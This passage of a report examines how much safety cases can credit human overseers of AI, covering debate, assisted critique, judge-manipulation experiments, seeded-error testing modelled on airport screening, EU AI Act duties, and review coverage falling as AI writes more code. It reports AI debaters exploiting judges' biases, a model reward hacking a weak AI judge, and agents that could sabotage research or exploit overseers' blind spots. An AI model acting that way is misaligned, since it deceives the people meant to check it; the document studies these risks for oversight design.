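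The main drawback of having doctors practise without AI is that some patients go without its help. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. At those rates, a clinic that turned the AI off for one in five of 1,000 examinations would find adenomas in about 16 fewer patients. The difference could be close to zero for experienced doctors like those in Norway, whom AI did not help. It would be larger for less experienced doctors, who may also need the practice most.

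A hospital can avoid this drawback with scans, because they do not change while someone reads them. Radiologists could record their own reading before they see the tool's, or practise on old scans with known diagnoses. Either would take staff time. If 20 radiologists each practised for an hour a week, for example, the hospital would lose 20 hours a week, or about half of a full-time post. Neither method has been shown to prevent deskilling from AI, but both would give radiologists the kind of practice recommended in the retention research.

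Casner and colleagues recommend more practice at navigation and diagnosis, in flight or during regular training. They say there is good evidence that computer-based simulators can help maintain these skills. Such simulators may be much cheaper than a full cockpit simulator. Bainbridge likewise thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. The cost of realistic simulators also limits research. According to Inside Science, one expert considered 16 pilots a reasonable number for Casner's study because such experiments are so costly and difficult.

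The content of practice matters as well as the amount. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in Casner's failure tests than those who did not. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of investigating a problem. This is a reason to keep changing the errors that AI overseers practise on.

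Pilots could also preserve their skills by predicting what the automation should do next and checking that it does. This requires little equipment or flying time, but pilots must closely watch a system that seldom fails, and Casner and colleagues question whether people can get better at sustaining that attention. A software company might get more reliable practice by having its engineers write some changes themselves and diagnose some faults before asking the AI. They would work more slowly during those hours, and the company should allow for this when it decides how much human review its safety case can require.

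## What can a person still contribute when the AI is more capable?

An overseer may be well trained, rested and practised and still be unable to help, because the AI system acts too fast, does work they can't follow, or convinces them that its mistakes are correct. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee some systems. They also warn about making someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

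These difficulties lead to an argument that a safety case should give overseers no credit, meaning it should assume they always fail, if the AI system is much more capable than they are. Nuclear analysts sometimes make the same assumption about an operator as a first test of how much a plant depends on that person, but this argument would keep the assumption in the final assessment.

### Speed, comprehension and persuasion

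The credit formula multiplies coverage, detection and intervention, so the argument succeeds if any one of them falls close to zero.

**Speed** mainly reduces the intervention probability, because an overseer may recognise a harmful action too late to stop it. It also reduces coverage when the AI produces more than people can read. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that people can monitor only a fraction of such systems' output. For example, if reviewers can read 500 code changes a week and the AI's weekly output rises from 1,000 changes to 10,000, coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.05, however skilled the reviewers are.

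**Comprehension** affects how well a reviewer can detect errors. A reviewer who can't follow an AI's proof or design has no good reason to object to one part over another. They could still catch half the errors by rejecting half of everything at random, but they would also reject half the sound work. A detection probability is therefore weak evidence of comprehension without the false-alarm rate.

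**Persuasion** also reduces detection, and can leave overseers worse off than if they had never heard from the AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) cites evidence that judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers. Those advisers had instructions to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate.

Training can make this worse if it rewards an AI for convincing its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model that learned to win over a weak AI judge with tricks such as announcing that the judge was already convinced. In a post about the work, the researchers say that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. People may not fall for the same tricks, but rewarding a model for human approval gives it a similar incentive.

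The no-credit argument is weaker when the AI is better than people only on average. Berger and colleagues found that people can still reject many of an AI's wrong answers when it is usually right. A more capable system may make fewer errors that people can see, but we can't tell from its overall score how many remain.

### How debate and assisted critique work

Researchers have proposed using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. In debate (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and a person decides which is right. Rewarding the winner gives each system an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

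Suppose an AI has rewritten a company's payment software. One AI debater says the new version is safe, and the other says it pays customers twice if they cancel during a refund. The judge can test one cancellation instead of reading thousands of lines of code. In longer, recursive debates, the AIs keep dividing the disputed claim into smaller ones until they reach one a person can check. The method depends on it being harder to defend a lie than to refute it.

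Assisted critique is simpler. One model points out possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person checks whether each flaw is real. The overall detection probability is then:

detection = s × c + (1 − s) × u

Here s is the share of errors that the critic points out, c is the chance that the person confirms one of them, and u is the chance that the person finds an error the critic missed. If s is 0.7, c is 0.9 and u is 0.1 (illustrative figures), detection is 0.66, of which 0.63 comes from errors the critic pointed out. If the critic and the system under review share a blind spot, s will be low for those errors. The person may also search less carefully where the critic raises no objection, as the mammogram readers did when the computer marked nothing.

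### What the debate safety case assumes about its judges

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It considers a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, produces a paper, and is then reset. The developer trains it through debate to give correct answers and continues the training while the agent is in use.

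The safety argument has four main claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being right most of the time, the error rate stays low during use, and a few errors cannot cause a catastrophe. The second claim depends on human judgement, and it requires several things:

- People can judge the small questions at the end of a debate. The sketch covers conceptual and factual questions about AI research and excludes value judgements, partly because its designers expect people to be less biased on such questions.
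- People's random errors average out over the course of training.
- Their systematic errors, such as a consistent weakness for emotional arguments, stay within some limit.
- An AI model that imitates the human judges also has limited systematic error. The sketch relies on this simulated judge because people could not decide every debate themselves.

Judges' errors can therefore be partly systematic, but someone has to show that the systematic part is small enough, and overall accuracy is not enough to show this. Suppose judges favour the honest debater in 60% of debates. If they have the same 60% chance of being right on every question, honesty has the higher expected reward on every question, and training should encourage it. But if they are always right about 60% of questions and always wrong about the rest, training rewards the wrong answer on the other 40%, and adding judges with the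 same bias would not help.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They list three defeaters for this evidence: nobody knows what level of systematic error is low enough, good judgement in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers, and judges may have biases that researchers have not discovered. The simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent what people would decide. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be "one of the most challenging parts of this safety case", and say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

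A later proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, though nobody knows which ones. One debater may then overwrite that share of the judge's answers, so the other can win only with an argument that survives the changes. In theory this protects against the errors, at least if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

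Deciding which questions to count is difficult. Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters might steer half of their debates towards that 1%. The judges would then be wrong about half the time. A reader of the proposal also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answer. One reply was to spend more on accurate answers from larger expert teams, and another was to raise ε until the method stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. The second approach would give the developer a workable setting, but no evidence about how often its judges are wrong.

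### Does help improve judgement or only confidence?

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. Two studies from 2024 had better results. In one, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), people answered questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. People who read a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline without one. This shows that debate can give judges information they lack, which is easier than helping them evaluate reasoning they can see but can't follow.

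In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested a critic model that reviews code, both alone and with human contractors. The critic found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. Contractors working with the critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. The contractors therefore contributed mostly by rejecting false alarms, which makes a critic more usable but doesn't find errors it has missed.

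In newer experiments, people judged claims on unfamiliar subjects. The questions in Recchia and colleagues' two studies covered law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. The AI systems were from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, far weaker than current ones, and answered correctly 75% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments.

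| Experiment | Judges and their preparation | Comparison | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 192 online participants, with a tutorial of about 18 minutes and advice on questioning an AI | Before and after talking to the AI | 55% before, 71% after |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | 106 freelancers who had done a short version of the task | Online research with and without AI-written guidance | 74% without guidance, 73% with it |
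| Carro and colleagues, debate | Online participants without expertise in the subjects | Before and after reading a debate | 41% before, 58% after |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | Online participants without expertise in the subjects | Before and after questioning one AI that defended an assigned answer | 51% before, 49% after |

The first study shows why a rise in accuracy can be misleading. Participants improved by 16 percentage points but remained less accurate than the AI alone. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the AI had initially got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) reached the right answer. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. The researchers credited participants with exposing contradictions or combining evidence in only 40 cases, about one in five of the AI's initial errors.

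Half of the participants had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

In the second study, participants spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus for correct answers did not prevent this. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's suggestions for what to look up would help a beginner, which may explain why the guidance made no difference. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, although a group that small may include unusually able people by chance.

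Carro and colleagues similarly found that questioning a single AI adviser made people more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Debate did improve accuracy, which is better evidence for Buhl and colleagues' approach. But the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, so there was a lot to correct. With only about 90 judges in the test, a final score of 58% on questions with two options is also statistically compatible with guessing.

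Combining separate judgements in a vote weighted by each judge's confidence worked better, and the accuracy of these votes rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Voudouris warns that juries help only when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, because a vote can amplify a shared bias.

The results were less encouraging for AI judges. Debate helped some models and harmed others. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could have been due to chance. This is a problem for Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which relies on an AI model to imitate the human judge, because good results with people would not show that the model judges equally well.

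### When a debater tries to manipulate the judge

The debaters in those experiments argued for assigned answers but had no instructions to exploit the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side has such instructions. They had AI models debate who was guilty in detective stories and told one side to use technical jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to early information. Each of 369 participants completed a practice round with feedback and then judged one debate.

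On average, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four tactics seemed to help, but there were too few judges to establish the effect of any one. The researchers had kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the average may be higher than it would be without this selection. But a model trained against human judges might find more effective tactics.

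Only 30% of participants identified the side that had used the tactics. Of those, 48% sided with it, compared with 63% of the others. This might suggest that training judges to recognise manipulation would help. But participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, so those two may have been easier. Even so, a developer should vary the speaking order before claiming that its judges have little systematic error.

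### Is checking easier than doing?

One reply to the no-credit argument is that a person can often check work they could not have produced. Multiplying two large prime numbers is much easier than working out which primes produced a given result. An engineer who could not have written a faster version of a program can still run it and compare its output with the original's. If such a check exists, the AI's greater ability need not make problems harder to detect.

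The reply fails when a flaw is as hard to find as the solution was. Debate researchers call one version of this problem an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can locate with the computing power available. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate designed to avoid this. One AI divides its case into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. According to Buhl and colleagues, the method gives no answer when small changes in those estimates would change the conclusion. That is safe, but it would make the method less useful if many important questions had this sensitivity.

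Checking work can even be harder than doing it. Recchia and colleagues cite research in which language models could write a correct program but often failed to show that a subtly faulty one was wrong. Experienced researchers may also know that a plan is poor without being able to explain why step by step, so a debate might never reveal what they know.

A better procedure can sometimes make up for a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, giving the first debater a second turn let a weakened AI judge support nearly the same accuracy as a normal judge without that turn. But this was on mathematics problems, where the researchers could check the answers. A safety case could reasonably credit people for checking work only if evaluators have measured how well people detect errors in that kind of work.

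### Authority over slow and irreversible steps

People also don't have to match the AI's speed if it cannot take the most serious steps without their approval. A company could let an agent edit a test copy freely but require a person's approval before it deletes the only backup or releases a new model. A person would then review every such step, and refusing would nearly always prevent the harm.

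Slow oversight can also help in other situations. Gaube and colleagues describe overseers who examine results over days or weeks and then have a system retrained or redesigned. This can prevent future harm without anyone having to catch each error as it happens, and it gives organisations time to consult other experts. Feakins and colleagues criticise the idea that arguments about training and culture matter only for weaker systems. They suggest that the more capable a system is, the more it may need a safe organisation around it.

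But the authority to stop an AI does not make a person better at recognising harmful steps. Someone who can stop every irreversible step but recognises only one harmful step in ten lets the other nine through. An AI might lower that detection rate further by giving persuasive reasons for each request. The extra time that the approval process provides is valuable only if people use it to get evidence the AI does not control, such as an independent test.

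Harm can also build up through steps that seem minor. Buhl and colleagues worry that an agent could sabotage research over a long period with statements that are misleading but not technically false. None of these statements would trigger a rule about irreversible actions. They propose resetting the agent, which makes such a campaign harder to coordinate, but most companies would find it difficult to reset the agents they use every day.

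### A cap instead of zero

A safety case could also limit the overseer's credit without removing it, as the chemical industry does for operators who respond to alarms. This would still take into account the evidence that people catch some errors.

The chemical industry's limit lets an analyst assume that a well-supported operator fails one time in ten, which would be much too generous for many kinds of AI oversight. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants failed to correct the AI's initial answer about six times in ten, even when the AI's self-corrections are counted as successes. A limit on assumed reliability is useful only if it is no higher than the reliability overseers can achieve.

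That level may fall as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. A cap based on an older model could therefore be too high for a stronger one.

A cap on average performance also offers little protection against an AI that chooses when to misbehave. Suppose overseers catch half of all errors but none of a particular kind. A cap of 50% would match their record on ordinary mistakes, but an AI that had learned to exploit the kind they miss could get every harmful action past them.

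## What evidence shows that an overseer is competent?

From December 2027, EU law will require many organisations to assign competent people to oversee their AI systems. The law does not specify a test of competence, so an organisation might offer anything from a course certificate to a measured detection rate as evidence. Some of the best evidence comes from seeded errors, which are planted deliberately to see whether the overseer catches them. Airports have used this method for more than 20 years to check whether security staff notice weapons in X-ray images.

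### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies, the Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

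According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. Since the article lists competence and training separately, proof of training alone should not be enough to show competence. But the article does not say how competent overseers must be.

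Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The later date probably applies to a hospital's scan-reading tool, because medical devices have such rules.

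The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a broader duty on AI literacy, which covers all staff who work with AI. Organisations previously had to ensure that these staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (new text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The weaker duty is reasonable for office workers who use a chatbot, but it would be a poor standard for overseers because a safety case relies on what particular people can do.

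### Are training records enough?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests as ways to assess human oversight. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has attended training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist is quick to complete, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers never caught an error. In a test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded which errors they noticed and whether they intervened correctly. Tests cost more, need people with research skills, and may not predict how overseers would perform in a different workplace.

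Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. For a safety case, that would allow too many organisations to skip the test, because a complete set of training records can give a clear checklist result without containing a detection rate.

Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators and customers can see that an organisation appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person is able to overrule the system, so procedure is "a poor proxy" for ability. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has a commercial interest in the problem, but the knee-scan study supports the point, since wrong advice misled many clinicians despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss how hard it is to enforce the Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias. An auditor can check that an overseer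 has heard a warning, but not whether the overseer remembers it when the system gives a wrong answer.

Records are arguably a necessary minimum. Gaube and colleagues hold that an organisation has to train its overseers and give them a place in its structure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Records can establish part of the first condition, such as a code reviewer's authority to reject a change. They can also reveal some failures without an experiment. For example, oversight is inadequate if nobody on the night shift has authority to stop the system. A missing record is therefore stronger evidence against an overseer than a complete record is in the overseer's favour.

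For nuclear operators, Adelard adds general digital skills and an understanding of computing, data, language and ethics to the competences mentioned earlier, but gives no test or pass mark for any of them. It does divide error handling into stages, in which an operator first suspects that something may be wrong, then establishes that there is an error, finds its cause, and stops it from doing more harm. A test could record the stage at which each overseer fails. Someone who never suspects a problem may need different training, while someone who suspects one but can't confirm it may need better information from the system. Adelard also wants operators to challenge the system when they feel it necessary, even if they turn out to be wrong. A test that punished every false alarm would discourage this.

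### From certificates to real errors

The table lists five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training certificate | The person attended a course | It does not measure ability |
| Knowledge test | The person knows how the system fails and what to do about it | People can describe an error and still overlook one |
| Simulator exercise | The person can find and handle chosen errors under realistic conditions | People know they are taking a test, and errors are usually more common than at work |
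| Seeded errors in live work | The person catches planted errors during an ordinary shift | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
| Real errors caught | The person catches the errors that matter | Nobody may know how many errors the person missed |

The order assumes that the organisation runs each test well. A demanding simulator exercise, like those airline pilots take, is better evidence than ten obvious seeded errors.

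Real errors are the most relevant evidence, but they seldom give a detection rate. If a code reviewer caught five harmful changes last year, there may have been five in total or 50. The company needs another way to find what the reviewer missed, such as having a second team re-examine a random sample of approved changes. A hospital could follow up patients to learn who really had a bleed. With seeded errors, the organisation already knows the total because it planted them.

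### How airports plant false weapons

Schwaninger and Wales trace seeding to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for radar operators and industrial inspectors. In airports, seeding is called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the security officer, known as a screener, reports a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it added that item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

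*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports applying EU rules retrain screeners who score below a minimum on threat image projection, and that these screeners must pass a separate test before they return to screening. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration has used the method to evaluate individual officers and plan their training, according to its archived page *Threat Image Projection*.

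Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined whether this trust in the scores is justified. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first estimated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences in performance rather than chance. About 100 planted images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images were hard enough to keep the average detection rate below 90%. The images have to be this hard because the scores can't separate strong screeners from weak ones if nearly everyone catches nearly everything.

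A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a rough grouping. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues cite advice to reach at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when the number of images grows by a factor of k:

new reliability = (k × old reliability) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If 100 images per screener give a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images per screener and reaching 0.9 would take about 390. The airport aimed to plant images in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to check roughly 13,000 bags to see 390 images.

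Scores can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting planted images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' scores on planted images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items past 474 of the screeners. The scores predicted the covert test results. Most tests of overseers have weaker support than this, but each screener faced only two or three covert tests on average, too few to check any one person's score.

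Earlier results were mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a modest correlation between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005) found that scores were reliable for checked baggage but not for cabin baggage, possibly because the planted images in cabin bags were too easy to spot.

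The usual score also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would get a perfect one. Some airport systems avoid this by showing stored images of whole bags, some with a weapon and some without. An organisation that uses AI could similarly mix outputs known to be correct with the seeded errors and count how often overseers reject the correct ones.

Planted images make targets more common, which should reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets (the low-prevalence effect). But the measured detection rate applies only while the planting continues. If a company planted errors in 3% of its AI's outputs for a month and then stopped, errors would become rare again and its reviewers might miss more of them.

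AI overseers would also need a safeguard like the airport's second look at the bag. If a code reviewer approved a planted flaw, the company's software would have to remove it before anyone used the code. A hospital would have to correct a false scan reading before it affected a patient's treatment.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose that an overseer catches each seeded error with probability p and that the results are independent. The chance of catching all n errors is pⁿ. To claim a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, an organisation needs enough seeded errors that an overseer with a lower rate would catch them all no more than one time in 20:

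0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The overseer must therefore catch 59 out of 59. For a claim of 99%, the same calculation gives 298.1, so the overseer must catch 299 out of 299. The table also shows how many errors the test needs if the overseer misses one, and how many items an organisation would need to wait for if it relied on real errors that occur once in 1,000 items.

| Detection rate claimed, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed, none missed | Seeded errors needed, one missed | Items needed to see as many real errors, none missed |
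|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | About 29,000 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | About 59,000 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | About 299,000 |

An overseer who checks 200 items a day would need almost 1,500 working days, or more than six years, to get through 299,000 items. The AI system would have changed many times by then. If the organisation seeded errors in 2.9% of items, as the airport did, the overseer would meet 299 seeded errors in about 10,300 items, or 52 working days. The overseer would meet the 59 errors needed for the lower claim in about ten working days.

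Requiring a perfect score would fail many competent overseers. Someone who catches 99% of errors on average has only a 55% chance of catching all 59, so nearly half of such overseers would fail a test meant to show that they catch at least 95%. The organisation may then be tempted to let people retake the test until they pass. Someone who catches 95% of errors on average has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on one attempt, but about a 22% chance of at least one in five attempts. To keep its claim valid, the organisation should decide before the test how many errors to seed and how many misses to allow, and report every attempt.

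Most of the overseers in the experiments described earlier were far below 95%. For them, estimating the actual rate is more useful than testing for near-perfection. If an overseer catches 80 of 100 seeded errors, the true rate probably lies between about 71% and 87%. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands gave each tester only one seeded error, so it could provide an estimate of the group's refusal rate but very little evidence about any individual.

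### What can make the result misleading?

Overseers may catch seeded errors because they look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, that 26% showed unrealistic scenes, and that 34% had at least one of these problems. The airport's average detection rate was 88%, so if screeners caught every odd-looking image, they caught only about 82% of the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for image flaws instead of weapons.

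One remedy is to inspect the seeded errors before using them. The defence company QinetiQ reviews planted images for the UK's regulator and transport department, according to its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. An organisation that uses AI could go further and plant mistakes that its system has actually made. It could ask people outside the oversight team to sort the planted errors from new ones. If they do no better than chance, an artificial appearance is unlikely to explain the overseers' scores. But the organisation can reuse only mistakes that somebody has noticed, and those that nobody has found may be harder to spot.

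Overseers can also learn to recognise planted test items. In Buser and colleagues' study, each airport screener saw an average of about 1,650 planted images over four years. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images, with four views of each item, and replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Many screeners therefore probably saw the same weapon several times. Similarly, a code reviewer who has seen a planted bug before may recognise it without understanding why it is dangerous.

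To prevent this, an organisation could retire each seeded error once an overseer has seen it, vary when errors appear, and compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of error. It could also run occasional covert tests designed by a separate team, as airports do. Colleagues may still warn one another about the tests. Overseers who know about the seeding may also be more alert. This is useful while seeding continues, but it makes their scores a poor guide to how they would perform without it.

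A group of overseers can have a good average even if one of them is weak. Suppose 19 of a hospital's 20 radiologists catch 97% of the AI tool's errors and the last catches 60%. Their average is just over 95%, but if the weakest radiologist works alone at night, the hospital misses four in ten of the errors that reach a person on that shift. Dividing 59 seeded errors among all 20 would not reliably reveal this, because each person would see about three, and the weakest would catch all three about 22% of the time.

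The hospital should therefore set a minimum number of seeded errors for each person and report the lowest scores as well as the average. Scores also depend on how difficult the errors are to catch. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends allowing for how hard each item is to recognise, the angle from which it appears, and how cluttered the bag is. Even with these precautions, some low scores will be bad luck. If 100 overseers who all truly catch 90% of errors see 20 each, about four of them will catch 15 or fewer. The hospital should test low scorers further before concluding that they are incompetent.

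Competence is hardest to show for errors unlike any that the organisation has planted to test its overseers. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the planted images were mostly of bombs, along with guns, knives and a smaller group of other items, so a high score is weak evidence that a screener would spot a weapon of an entirely new design. The range of possible AI failures is wider than the range of weapons a bag can contain.

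A test that uses seeded errors can greatly overstate an overseer's detection rate if it leaves out some kinds of real error. Suppose an overseer catches 95% of errors of the kinds in the test but misses all errors of other kinds, which make up one in five real errors. The overall detection rate is then 76%. Adding more seeded errors of the same kinds would make the 95% estimate more precise without revealing the problem.

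An organisation can reduce this risk by basing its seeded errors on a systematic study of how the system could fail, and by asking an independent team to invent kinds of error that the overseers have never practised catching. It should report detection rates separately for each kind. If overseers catch nearly as many of the invented kinds as of the familiar ones, there is some reason to expect them to catch other new errors. But the independent team can plant only the errors it can think of, and a more capable AI system may make others.

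## How should the credit change as people, models and workloads change?

A test with seeded errors shows how well an overseer performed in one period, with one version of the AI system and one workload. A safety case may rely on the result for years. In that time reviewers leave, the skills of those who stay may fade, the developer updates the model, the workload grows, and managers relax checks that never seem to find anything. These changes can make a safety case false even if it was true at launch and its text has stayed the same.

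### Why practice moves towards the limit

In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described everyday work as taking place between three limits. Beyond the first, the organisation loses too much money; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers who want to save money push practice away from the first limit, staff who want to save effort push it away from the second, and both pressures tend to move it towards the third. Nobody has to be reckless for this to happen, because each step is small and makes sense to the person who takes it. Uber's decision to put one person instead of two in each test car, months before the fatal crash in Tempe, fits this account.

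Rasmussen also argued that the safety limit is hard to see in a system with several layers of protection, because a failure in one layer usually has no visible effect. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), a blog post on self-driving cars, gives the example of a car with two computers, each able to take over from the other. If one crashes every ten minutes, passengers may notice nothing all day, but both will fail together far sooner than the designers calculated. A reliable AI system can hide a poor overseer in the same way. If a model makes one harmful error a year, a reviewer who has stopped reading its work will look as good as a careful one for most of that year.

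*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* treats organisational drift as a possible first stage of a catastrophe. In this scenario, staff rely too much on the current model and let their defences weaken, which a later model exploits.

### More code for the same reviewers

Of these changes, workload has the best recent evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put the average engineer's quarterly output of code at eight times its 2021–2025 level. At that time Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, according to Fortune (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), citing Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, reported that the share was over 90% by September. According to the filing, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was also more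 than 45 times the 2024 level. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) called this a rise in productivity, but the figure measures the volume of code, which is what reviewers have to deal with.

If Anthropic's engineers had just enough time in 2024 to read all of one another's code, and they read no faster now, they could read about 2% of the code written today. This figure is calculated from those assumptions, not measured from the engineers' actual reviews. The company now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. But in its February and April safety arguments, it gave credit to human code review without stating how much code each person reviewed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that credit was still justified after the summer.

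*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on better access to a different company, a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged. The researchers analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers. By April 2026 each active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. The total number of changes had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

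The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes. The table applies the human review rates to the growth in volume, starting from 100 changes.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
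| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by nobody | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

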